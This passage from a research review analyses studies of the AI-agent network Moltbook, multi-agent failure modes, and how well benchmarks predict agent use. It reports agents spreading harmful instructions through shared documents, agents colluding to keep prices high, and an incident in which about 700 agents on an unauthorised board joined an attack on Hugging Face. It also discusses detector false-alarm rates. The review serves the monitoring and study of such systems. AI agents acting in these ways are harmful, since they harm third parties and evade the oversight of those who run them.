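| Price and colleagues | February 8 | 20,040 | 15,083 |
| Li, Li and Zhou | February 8 | 290,251 | 38,830 (post authors only) |
| Li | February 10 | 226,938 | 55,932 |
| Feng and colleagues | February 28 | 1,044,201 | 148,335 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | March 9 | 1,312,238 | 120,852 |
| De Marzo and colleagues | October 6 | 4,189,979 | 184,909 |

Longer studies find more agents because each agent that ever wrote something stays in the total. This probably explains most of the difference between 148,000 and 185,000 agents. It can't explain why the first two studies differ by a factor of 14 in posts, since they end on the same day. Their crawlers must have missed different amounts. Li describes the 226,938 posts as the complete public record until February 10, but Feng and colleagues have about 371,000 posts from February 9 alone. Almost all of those were short pieces of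 code that created units of a digital token.

Comments are harder to collect than posts. The site returns at most 100 comments per request, and Price and colleagues collected no more than that for each post, so their data are least complete for the most popular posts. De Marzo and colleagues made repeated requests, but still excluded discussions with 100 or more comments from much of their analysis. These discussions make up 0.49% of posts but contain about 62% of all comments. The team also removed posts that spam bots had flooded, which contained about half of the comments it had stored. None of the studies' data can include agents that read and vote but never write.

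The open database caused a more serious problem than inflated registrations. Li cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that outsiders could post as any agent. Until Moltbook replaced its access keys, a post may not have come from the agent named as its author, and the public data don't show which posts are affected. Price and colleagues therefore make no claims about who or what wrote the posts. Even with the new keys, a post may not be the agent's own work, since owners can still tell their agents what to write. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a later study, also did not verify that its accounts were non-human.

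### Did the agents influence each other?

De Marzo and colleagues found that Moltbook shared many statistical patterns with human forums. A few posts attracted very large discussions while most attracted little, and a ten-hour-old post received new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, much as on Twitter. On Reddit, upvotes grow in proportion to comments, but on Moltbook they grew in proportion to comments^0.79, so a discussion with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes.

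These patterns are weak evidence that agents affected each other. If a feed shows popular posts first, those posts will receive more comments even if every commenter ignores what the others wrote.

Feng and colleagues looked more directly for effects of approval. They calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. Among the agents with the most karma, the site's running total of approval, this share was about 60%, compared with the just under 50% expected if the most upvoted post fell at a random point in an agent's history. The researchers concluded that rewards make agents post more. But an agent's most upvoted post may come early for other reasons, such as weaker competition in the site's first days. Price and colleagues found that the earliest quarter of posters received an average of 1,692 upvotes and the latest quarter about two, partly because the early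 ones had more time to collect them.

Li, Li and Zhou reached the opposite conclusion about feedback. They define socialisation as a change in an agent's behaviour caused by sustained interaction, beyond the drift that would have happened anyway. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of ten and measured whether the next group moved closer in meaning to the best-scoring posts and further from the worst-scoring ones. The results were nearly the same when they shuffled the scores at random, so votes had no detectable effect on what the agents wrote about. Commenting on a post also didn't make an agent's next 20 posts more similar to it.

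The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because one measured how much agents posted and the other measured what they posted. An agent could post more after a success without changing the subject. Feng and colleagues found that 71% of agents moved away from their stated personas after their most popular post, but this doesn't show that the agents moved towards what readers liked. Token posts made up 57% of their data, so an agent that had its most popular post early and then started creating tokens would also appear to move away from its persona. The negative result is limited too, because the test needs at least 20 posts from an agent and the average author had written about seven. It therefore describes unusually busy agents over 12 days.

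The evidence for social norms comes from reactions to the same flood of token posts. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the flood in communities devoted to other subjects, and classified 305 of them as complaints. The agents may have been enforcing a norm that had developed on Moltbook, or language models may complain about any feed full of code. Researchers could test which explanation is right by showing the same feed to agents that had never used the site.

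Some disagreements come from definitions. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 85.6% of discussions are flat, meaning no comment receives a reply, while De Marzo and colleagues report 13.2%. The first figure covers every discussion with at least one comment, including those with only one, which are always flat, and the second covers only discussions with at least 25. Both could be correct, and together they suggest that most discussions are tiny and that the larger ones usually contain some replies.

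Zerhoudi and colleagues also have the best evidence of what did change the agents' behaviour. They compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found six changes during the 40 days their data covers. Limits on posting took effect immediately. Agents mostly ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. This isn't a controlled experiment, because other things changed in the same weeks, but the known dates make it stronger evidence than a similarity between two activity curves. It may also explain why agents could be very active but barely respond to each other, since the checklist required them to take part whether or not anyone had written to them.

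### Separating people from agents

In the first week, posts about machine consciousness, a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism and hostility to humans made headlines. Li tried to find out whether agents had written such posts on their own or people had prompted them, using the heartbeat as a clue. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, while a person can prompt it at any moment. The method has four steps:

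1. Select the agents with at least five posts.
2. List the times between each agent's consecutive posts, ignoring comments and any interval under one second.
3. Divide the standard deviation of these intervals by their average, which gives the coefficient of variation (CoV).
4. Label the agent autonomous if the CoV is below 0.5 and human-influenced if it is above 1.

For example, intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have a CoV of about 0.2. Intervals of half an hour, half an hour, 12 hours and 3 hours have the same average but a CoV of about 1.2. The method could classify only a small part of the population:

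| Label | Agents | Share of those with five posts | Share of all authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Too few posts | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

The labels themselves are doubtful, because an agent on a regular timer doesn't have to post every time it checks the site. If it posts with probability p at each check, independently of the others, its CoV is

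CoV = √(1 − p).

An agent that runs without human intervention and posts at a quarter of its checks has a CoV of 0.87, so it counts as unclear. It would have to post at more than three quarters of its checks to count as autonomous. Cautious instructions make such frequent posting less likely. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) studied agents with known instructions on Moltbook, and one agent's rules include "When in doubt, do not act."

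A break in service can push an agent's CoV above 1. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, by Li's estimate, after the discovery of its open database. If an agent posted exactly every four hours, with ten intervals before the outage and ten after, the 44-hour gap would raise its CoV from 0 to about 1.4, and the method would label this perfectly regular agent human-influenced. The published description of the method includes removing very short intervals but not removing this gap.

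Irregular timing also doesn't mean a person is typing. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 busiest agents still active at the end of their study acted at irregular intervals, yet most acted far too fast to be people. One performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds. These figures include comments, so they don't test Li's method exactly, but they show that automated accounts can work in bursts. The opposite error is also possible. If a person wrote a script to post the same advertisement every four hours, the method would classify it as autonomous.

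Li also looked at promotional language, signs that a post was completing an assigned task, exaggerated talk about being an AI, and the X accounts of the agents' owners. None of these was associated with posting regularity. Li concludes that the signals measure different kinds of human influence, but the result would be the same if regularity did not measure human influence at all.

Li had no posts already known to be prompted or unprompted, so he or she relied on the outage to validate the method. Moltbook had reset every agent's access key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that irregular agents returned first, making up 87.7% of the authors in the first six hours, but also attributes a rise in regular agents over the next few days to heartbeat agents resuming before people did. If every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, neither pattern clearly separates prompted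 from unprompted posting.

The dates of the outage are also uncertain. Li gives exact start and end times, on January 31 and February 3, that are 68 hours apart, not 44. Elsewhere the paper puts the start on February 1. Price and colleagues recorded 7,899 posts on February 2, and Li, Li and Zhou recorded about 164,000 comments and replies that day. Neither study has any comments from February 1, so the site was probably offline around then and back by February 2. If so, the period Li calls the "first six hours" after the restart actually came later.

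These problems weaken the paper's best-known conclusion, that people were behind the viral themes. Li traced six themes to the first post that used certain keywords and found that none came from an agent labelled autonomous. But only four of the six agents behind those posts had timing labels. If those four were drawn at random from the classifiable agents, there would be a 51% chance that none was autonomous. All six themes also became less common after the outage, but the novelty could have worn off or other posts could have crowded them out. People may well have started most of the themes, since owners had both the means and an audience, but the timing data add little support for this.

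Li's evidence of coordinated accounts is much stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected up to February 5, nearly all of them on that day. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. In the separate data of Li, Li and Zhou, two of these accounts wrote about 18% of all comments. The accounts' comments were more varied than those of other agents, so several operators may have run them, but independent agents would be unlikely to comment so close together. This test also doesn't require deciding whether any one account is autonomous.

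### Two networks from the same posts

Researchers who study a population's structure have to decide what connects two agents. Price and colleagues made two networks from one dataset. The first connects agents that posted in the same submolt, and the second connects each agent to the agents whose posts it commented on.

The first rule creates connections very quickly. If 8,000 agents post in a general community, they form 32 million pairs, even if none of them reads another's post. The researchers found about that many connections, mostly because of one such community. They gave less weight to connections from large communities, kept the strongest 10%, and used the same method to divide both networks into groups:

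| | Shared communities | Comments on posts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 9,999 | 14,067 |
| Connections | about 3.2 million | 108,512 |
| Groups | 79 | 56 |
| Modularity | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Connections between groups | 35% | 70% |

Modularity measures how much more concentrated connections are within groups than they would be by chance. The first network seems to show a population divided into fairly separate communities, but in the second, agents mostly comment across those divisions. When the researchers left out every submolt with more than 100 posters, only 804 agents remained and modularity rose to 0.90. The number of groups also depends on a software setting, which the researchers had changed because the default produced a few very large groups.

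Only the second network can show whether attention is mutual. In it, 1% of connections were matched by one in the other direction. This figure understates conversation, because the data include comments on posts but not replies to comments. If agent A writes a post, B comments on it and A answers underneath, the network contains a connection from B to A but none from A to B. Zerhoudi and colleagues, whose data cover a longer period and include some nested comments, found 3.3%. They compare this with 22–60% on human platforms, but the 22% is the share of Twitter connections in which two people follow each other, and following someone takes less effort than commenting on their posts.

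Neither network records which posts an agent read. Researchers need that information to study how a malicious instruction could spread, because an agent can act on a post without commenting on it or posting in the same community.

### Repeat studies and other agents

De Marzo and colleagues made the longest check on the early findings by extending their analysis from the launch period to eight months. The unusual relationship between votes and comments persisted, as did the decline in attention as posts aged, but the early patterns in the number of comments per post and the depth of discussions did not. Researchers whose data ended in February could easily have presented all four as lasting features of agent societies.

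Four of the studies report low reciprocity, with estimates from 1% to 3.3%. These estimates are not fully independent, because they all cover the same weeks on the same site. All the studies concern Moltbook, so they can't show which results would hold on another network of agents.

They also can't easily show which patterns are unique to agents. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* names the lack of comparable human data as its most important gap. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting et al., 2026) argues that comparisons with human networks aren't very useful, because agents have different motivations and ways of communicating. That is a fair objection to judging agents by human standards of friendship or conversation, but anyone who claims that a pattern is unique to agents still needs to check whether people discussing the same topics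 produce it too.

Moltbook is probably a poor guide to agents that need something from each other. Its agents lost nothing by ignoring a reply, whereas a buying agent that ignores a seller's offer may fail at its task. The influence of shared instructions is more likely to carry over to other networks. If 185,000 agents download the same checklist, they aren't 185,000 independent observations of agent behavior, and one edit to the checklist can change all of them within hours. Agents elsewhere also share models, tool descriptions and add-ons, so a sudden change across many owners' agents may have a single cause.

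An open platform is also a good place to test methods before applying them elsewhere. Researchers could run their own agents on Moltbook, prompt some by hand, let the rest run on their timers, and keep a private record of which they prompted. They could then measure how often a method like Li's labels each group correctly. On a commercial platform, where outsiders can't see most of the activity, the same test would need the operator's cooperation.

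## Which signs would show that a population of agents is in trouble?

Agents that pass every test alone can still fail as a group, because a test of one agent leaves out how other agents react to it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts these failures into three modes. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two of a company's agents each assume the other is backing up a database. In conflict, agents with different goals get in each other's way. For example, if hundreds of ticket-buying agents reload a railway's website every second to buy first, the site may crash for all of them. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete, for example by keeping prices high.

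Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that can lead to these failures: private information, the effects of how agents are connected, pressures that favour badly behaved agents, unstable reactions between agents, a lack of trust or credible promises, goals or abilities that appear only in the group, and new openings for attackers.

The taxonomy doesn't tell an operator when to step in. That takes something measurable, and four kinds of failure have a fairly clear sign:

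| Failure | Measurable sign |
|---|---|
| Shared errors | The correlation between agents' errors |
| Spreading errors or instructions | How many further agents each affected agent affects |
| Unstable feedback | Whether a disturbance grows as agents react to it |
| Collusion | Prices that stay above the competitive level |

### Shared errors

Suppose a company has several agents check every payment, so that one agent's mistake won't matter. This only works if the agents make mistakes on different payments. If there are N equally reliable agents and the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ, averaging their judgements reduces error as much as averaging

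N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents would. A thousand agents with a ρ of 0.1 protect like about ten. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ.

This formula describes averages and can greatly underestimate the risk of disasters. If each agent is wrong about 1% of payments, ten independent agents will all be wrong about the same payment roughly once in 10²⁰ payments. But if the correlation of 0.1 comes from a shared component that sometimes fails, all thousand agents could be wrong about the same payment roughly once in 1,000 payments.

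*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. It compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

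These percentages aren't values of ρ, because they leave out questions that only one model got wrong. In a test that comes closer to measuring ρ, the researchers had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, then compared some of the ratings with their own. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. At that correlation, 20 models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The real correlation may be lower, because a mistake in a human rating counts as an error by every model.

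Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if each firm had chosen at random. Some of that 20% were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not every shared rejection was a mistake.

Newer models still share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would be right 95% of the time.

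Agreement on an answer marked wrong can also mean that the answer key is wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 of about 12,000 questions. They all chose the same answer on one of these questions, and the paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test.

An ecosystem graph can help find the sources of shared errors. It maps which products depend on which models, and which models depend on which datasets or earlier models. If 600 of 1,000 shopping agents run on one model, the graph shows that a single fault in that model could affect all 600, even if they are sold under 50 brand names. Hammond and colleagues recommend monitoring whole networks in this way.

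However, such a map would miss much of the correlation that Kim and colleagues found. Among the 349 models, sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. Models with neither in common still agreed about 40% of the time, three times the rate expected by chance. Maps also depend on what companies disclose. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Comparing errors could reveal dependencies missing from the map.

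### Spread from agent to agent

Errors can also build up as agents pass work along. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite how well it could answer factual questions about them. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. An average loss of about 6% per rewrite is enough to cause this, and might well seem acceptable in a test of a single rewrite.

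The reproduction number, R, measures whether a problem will keep spreading. It is the average number of further agents that each affected agent affects. If an affected agent passes a false claim to d others before someone corrects it, and each of them adopts it with probability q, then

R = d × q.

If R is above 1, the number of affected agents tends to grow until few unaffected ones are left. If R is below 1, the spread dies out. One affected agent then leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, including itself, so an R of 0.8 gives an average of five.

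Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, gave one of six copies of the model grok-4.3 a false claim and varied how many others each copy could talk to:

| Links per agent | Agents affected directly by the first | Share of the other agents affected in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

The middle column covers 36 tasks, and the last column covers 12 of them. A third of the agents that heard the claim adopted it, however many links there were. The six copies may not have decided independently, because the same numbers would appear if every listener adopted the claim on 12 tasks and none did on the other 24. With five links, every agent hears the claim in the first round, so it can't spread much further even though the first number is above 1.

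Links also let agents compare answers. Niu and colleagues calculate that if agents are independently right 65% of the time, each needs answers from 16 neighbours, plus its own, for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of neighbours gives at most the equivalent of about ten independent answers, so extra links would add to the spread without reaching 90%.

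*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) estimated R in simulated workplaces of 30 assistants, where harmful instructions spread through shared documents. Assistants affected early on passed the instructions to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, and R fell below 1 as unaffected assistants ran out. The spread was uneven, as 53% of affected assistants affected nobody and the most active 20% caused 69% of the spread. In one run, one document led to 22 of the 30 cases. Checking the most widely read documents first would therefore probably be more efficient than checking documents at random.

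Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) are less alarmed in *Mind Viruses*. They put one agent with a self-spreading idea, such as devotion to whales or AI supremacy, into a team of six coding agents. Harmful ideas spread less than harmless ones, the most advanced models tended to resist better, and a short warning made agents almost immune. They consider the risk "real but currently limited". The two results are compatible because the workplace study's researchers had tuned the instructions for each target model, which took about 4,000 trial jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. R depends on the message, the connections between agents and the attacker's effort, as well as the model.

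Testing one agent on ordinary work reveals little about q. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested four model set-ups on 20 tasks in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. The agents took a harmful action on 0–5% of the tasks when they started fresh, but on 40–95% when they took over a history in which another model was about to take that action. The low rates are uncertain, since zero cases in 20 is consistent with a true rate of up to 14%.

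Agents that share an instruction file, like those on Moltbook, can all change at once without influencing each other, so a rising count of affected agents doesn't prove that a problem is spreading between them. If the file caused the change, cutting the links between agents won't help. To tell the two causes apart, investigators need to know what each agent read before its behaviour changed.

### Unstable feedback

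In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million by reacting to each other's prices. Two rules that don't look dangerous on their own can cause this. Suppose one seller always charges 1% less than its rival, and the rival always charges 25% more than the first seller. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25 ≈ 1.24, so a $50 book costs more than $1 million after 47 rounds.

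The sign to measure is the ratio of the size of each round of agents' reactions to the size of the round before. If the ratio is above 1, a disturbance grows. A ratio just below 1 is also a warning, because the system recovers slowly. A disturbance halves every round at a ratio of 0.5, but takes about 14 rounds to halve at 0.95. Operators could therefore watch whether prices or waiting times take longer to return to normal after small shocks.

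In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to study how agents trade. In the larger version, agents acting for 100 customers search for, message and pay agents acting for 300 invented businesses. A customer might want certain Mexican dishes from a restaurant with live music. The customer's benefit is the value of the order minus its price, and an order has no value unless it meets every requirement.

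The best models came close to the highest possible total benefit when their search tool returned the three best matches. When an ordinary search tool returned 100 results instead of three, the total benefit fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (set to reason very little) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also chose the first offer they received 60–100% of the time, which gave it roughly a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later ones.

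This bias toward the first offer could start a feedback loop. If the fastest seller wins, sellers have a reason to spend less time on their offers, and buyers get worse deals. The sign would be sales that depend more and more on response time and less on price or quality. Bansal and colleagues didn't test whether this happens, because the agents in their market don't learn from earlier sales. Testing markets where the best offer arrives last would also help, since a buyer who takes the first of several equal offers is no worse off.

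### Collusion

Sellers react to each other's past prices in simulations by Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (*How language model agents reshape price competition*, 2026). In their main market, two sellers offer the same product and the cheaper one gets the sale, so competition should push the price down almost to cost. Most of the older pricing algorithms they tested ended up pricing close to cost.

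Language-model agents kept prices high when they saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every round. They competed the price down when they instead saw a summary of their own results and revised their pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds. Further tests in a market with differing products suggest that what the agents saw mattered more than the form of their answers, but the size of the effect is uncertain because each variant was run only five times.

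One run shows how prices can rise without any agreement. The language-model agent faced a simple program that raised its price one step after each sale and lowered it one step after each round without a sale. From round 3, the agent charged the same price as the program. Equal prices split the sales, so the program kept raising its price, and the agent followed. Both reached the highest allowed price in round 21 and stayed there. An auditor who looked only at the agent's model and prompt could not have predicted this, because the outcome also depended on the rival and on the data the agent received.

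The number of sellers also matters. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices rose by 22% with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. But five sellers don't guarantee competitive prices. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce instead of setting prices, and average prices were 12–32% above the competitive level, including in a market of five firms.

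The evidence on mixing different kinds of agents also seems contradictory. The fragility study found that putting language-model agents against an older learning algorithm stopped the collusion, while *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that mixing different language models did not reliably stop it. A likely reason is that language models are more like each other than like the older algorithm, which would fit the evidence on shared errors.

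One way to look for collusion is to estimate how a seller responds to its rival:

price now = a + b × own last price + c × rival's last price.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which c was positive, meaning that sellers followed each other's price rises and cuts. This could discourage anyone from cutting prices. But honest competitors' prices also move together when their costs change, so the test needs cost data.

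A search for steady high prices could miss some cases too. In some markets that Bichler and colleagues simulated, one agent set a high price, the other undercut it, and the first briefly lowered its price before raising it again. Prices kept moving but stayed above cost.

### Ten harmful runs in a million

Any of these signs can raise false alarms, and serious failures may be rare. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs in a week, of which ten are harmful. A detector catches 99% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises

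10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 real alarms and 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones,

so only about 1% of its alarms are real. It makes few mistakes per run, but there are 100,000 harmless runs for every harmful one.

Checking every alarm may still be worthwhile. At ten minutes each, the checks take about 168 hours, or a week for four people, which is a reasonable amount of work to stop ten thefts. But reviewers who find nothing 99 times out of 100 may stop looking carefully.

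A second check can remove most of the false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. The table assumes that it also catches 99% of the harmful runs it sees:

| Detection method | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| The original detector | 1,000 | 1% |
| A second check that repeats 1% of the false alarms | 10 | 49% |
| A second check that repeats half of the false alarms | 500 | 2% |
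| One detector that wrongly flags only 0.01% of runs | 100 | 9% |

The case in the third row is a real danger if both checks use similar language models, because both may misclassify the same harmless run.

Pooling alarms helps if the harmful runs have something in common. Suppose the million runs are split into 1,000 equal groups by which documents the agents read, with about one false alarm per group. If all ten harmful runs are in one group, it will have about 11 alarms, and the chance of at least one group reaching 11 through independent false alarms is about 1 in 100,000. If the harmful runs are in ten different groups, pooling doesn't help, because each of those groups will have about two alarms, and about a quarter of all groups have two or more false alarms. False alarms can also cluster, for example when a software update changes the behavior of many agents on the same day.

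A detector can reduce these clusters by comparing each agent with others that do the same kind of work and with its own past. An agent that tests a company's security, for example, will often do things that would be suspicious in a shopping agent. But very low false-alarm rates are hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one run in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 harmless runs with no false alarms. The workplace study tested a filter for harmful memories on 24 harmless ones that looked like instructions, and it wrongly flagged four. Those cases were deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower, but 24 examples are too few to tell how much lower.

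Careful review also takes time. If R is 1.5 and the review lasts five rounds of spread, new cases per round grow more than sevenfold. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that detecting a false claim did not reliably contain it unless the system also isolated the claim or undid its effects. A sensible compromise is to take a small, reversible step at the first alarm, such as pausing access to a suspicious document, and to save drastic measures for confirmed cases.

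### Evidence from outside simulations

The strongest field evidence is on collusion, though it comes from older pricing software. Many German petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing algorithms from 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a study that found this raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. Measuring margins largely rules out rising wholesale costs as an explanation. For language-model agents, the evidence on collusion covered here comes from simulations.

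The evidence on shared errors covers models that people use, but it was gathered on test questions and sample résumés rather than agents' daily work. In that work, agents with the same model may make different mistakes if their tools differ, and a faulty website may cause the same mistake in agents that rely on it, even if they run different models.

The Amazon bots produced unstable feedback in a real market, but they followed fixed rules. Microsoft's simulation used language-model agents but left out the learning that could create a feedback loop.

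Spread is the failure with the most worrying real incidents. Wu and colleagues summarise an investigation of OpenAI agents that shared information on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. It is unclear how they all found the board. They may have told each other about it, received the same information with their tasks, or found it independently, and only the first would count towards R. Moltbook's public data also don't show which posts an agent read. The estimates of R therefore come from experiments in which researchers could see every message. To estimate R for deployed agents, operators would have to record what each agent read before it acted and link those records across companies.

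## Do benchmark scores predict how agents behave in use?

Very few studies have checked whether benchmark scores predict how agents behave in use. A direct test would compare the benchmark scores of many agents with how well the same agents later did for real users. The closest comparison covered here, from OpenAI, is limited to six models and to safety decisions. Researchers know much more about why test scores and results in use can differ.

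### Weighting tasks by how often people need them

Suppose agent A succeeds at 90% of coding tasks and 40% of office tasks, while agent B succeeds at 75% and 65%. Which one is better depends on the mix:

| Task mix | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% coding, 20% office work | 80% | 73% |
| 40% coding, 60% office work | 60% | 69% |

The agents tie when coding makes up 62.5% of the work, so a buyer only needs to know whether coding is clearly above or below that share.

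Published rankings often weight their benchmarks by convention. The company Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index and, as the AI writer Sebastian Raschka explains, gives each of four categories 25% of the total. Its *Coding Agent Index 방법론* describes an index for programming agents that is an equal-weight average of three benchmarks. Equal weights are simple and transparent, but there is no reason to think they match the mix of tasks in anyone's actual work.

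Arena, a company that ranks AI models using the work people bring to its website, publishes data on real tasks. In one week, people gave its agents 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% were writing code and 8.9% were debugging it. Coding therefore made up about 26% of the tasks, so B would be the better choice for these users. Arena later analysed more than 1.7 million sessions and put 38.8% of tasks under Code, 39.0% under Chat and 69.1% under Work. A task can belong to several categories, so these shares add up to 147% and can't be used directly as weights. Even so, 26% and 38.8% are both well below 62.5%.

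A company choosing an agent for its staff would need to take a random sample of their tasks and assign each task to one category or split it between several. It should count tasks rather than tool calls or tokens, which give more weight to long jobs. It should also ask employees what work they would like to hand over to an agent. If the current agent is bad at office work, they may have stopped giving it that work, and the log would then overstate the importance of coding. The popularity of add-ons, which *Claw-Eval-Live* uses, can reveal some of this unmet demand.

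The better choice also depends on how much harm each kind of failure does. In 100 tasks with the 80/20 mix, A fails 8 coding and 12 office tasks, while B fails 20 coding and 7 office tasks. If a failed office task does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a failed coding task, B is the better choice even though A has the higher score.

In practice, rankings change with the type of work. When Arena introduced its categories, Claude Opus 5 at its "high" setting ranked first overall and for Work, but GPT-5.6 Sol led for Code. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna ranked more than 20 places lower for Chat than for Code. Reweighting can correct for differences between such categories but not within them. For example, if a company's coding tasks involve a huge, badly documented program and the benchmark's don't, no choice of weights will correct the coding score.

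### Five hours and 42 minutes

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, only one turn in a thousand lasts longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic says the two figures aren't directly comparable, so the gap between them doesn't show how much of the model's ability people use.

METR's figure measures a task's difficulty by how long a person would need to do it, while Anthropic's measures how long the agent runs. If an agent spends 20 minutes on a job that would take a person five hours, the job counts as a five-hour task under METR's method but a 20-minute turn in Claude Code. METR also tests agents without human interaction or real consequences. In Claude Code, a turn ends when the agent asks a question or the user interrupts, even if the job isn't finished.

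Running time also depends on the model's settings and how fast it generates text. Anthropic offers a mode in which one of its models generates text 2.5 times faster. If a 42-minute turn consisted entirely of generating text, this mode would cut it to 17 minutes with no change in the work. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), the median task takes Claude Opus 5.5 26.4 minutes at its "max" setting and 9.1 minutes at "high". The "max" setting scores somewhat better (1,380 against 1,315), but it can hardly make the model three times as capable.

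Anthropic nevertheless concludes that people give models less freedom than the models can handle, although it says in a footnote that it doesn't try to reason across the two measures. The conclusion may be right, but the gap between five hours and 42 minutes is not good evidence for it. Anthropic's internal data are more relevant. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, a Claude model judged both difficulty and success, and Anthropic's employees are not typical users.

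A fair comparison would require estimating how long a person would need for each real Claude Code task and recording whether the agent succeeded. The time estimates are possible, since OpenAI's study of Codex made them for real requests.

Tests can also underestimate agents. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites cybersecurity evaluations in which performance kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens used, up to 50 million. An evaluator who stops the agent much earlier will record failures that a user who allows more tokens might not see.

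### High scores and few users

Young (2026) argues in *Adoption Telemetry* that an agent can pass every benchmark and still lose its intended users. A benchmark can't detect this because those users don't take part in it. The operator's logs will show falling use, but not the reason. For example, employees may lack the authority to change how their team works, or checking the agent's output may take them as long as doing the job themselves.

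The argument is sound as a warning, but Young's figures don't show how often this happens. Young cites data tracking more than 120,000 workers, in which 82% of those who used AI kept using it from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% made it a consistent part of their work. These figures cover AI tools in general, and light use doesn't mean that workers abandoned the tools. Young proposes sorting groups of employees into five stages of adoption based on their logs. The method has worked on synthetic populations so far, but Young acknowledges that the thresholds between stages still need testing against real outcomes.

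Continued use doesn't prove that an agent works well either, since an employer may require it.

Unreliability is one plausible reason users might give up on an agent with a good score. Suppose two agents both score 80% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. One always succeeds at the same 80 tasks, while the other has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task. Someone who repeats the same jobs every week can learn which ones the first agent handles and trust it with those. The second agent has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of completing any given job five times in a row.

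The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy climbed steadily. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which uses CORE-Bench as its example, therefore recommends that evaluators keep studying a benchmark after agents reach top scores, because they can still measure reliability, efficiency, and how much an agent helps the person working with it.

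In the case studies for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of teams evaluated their deployed agents without benchmarks. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Five teams built their own benchmarks, but the tasks were too specialised to reuse easily elsewhere. Most of these teams therefore have no score to compare with their results, which is one reason for the lack of evidence on whether scores predict results.

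### Scoring agents on live use

Arena's agent service avoids some of these problems because users choose the tasks and do real work with the results. Each new session gets a randomly chosen model, whose name the user doesn't see. This matters because people who can choose may give their hardest tasks to the best model, which would make it look worse. With random assignment, Arena can estimate the effect of a model as

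effect = average result with this model − average result across all models.

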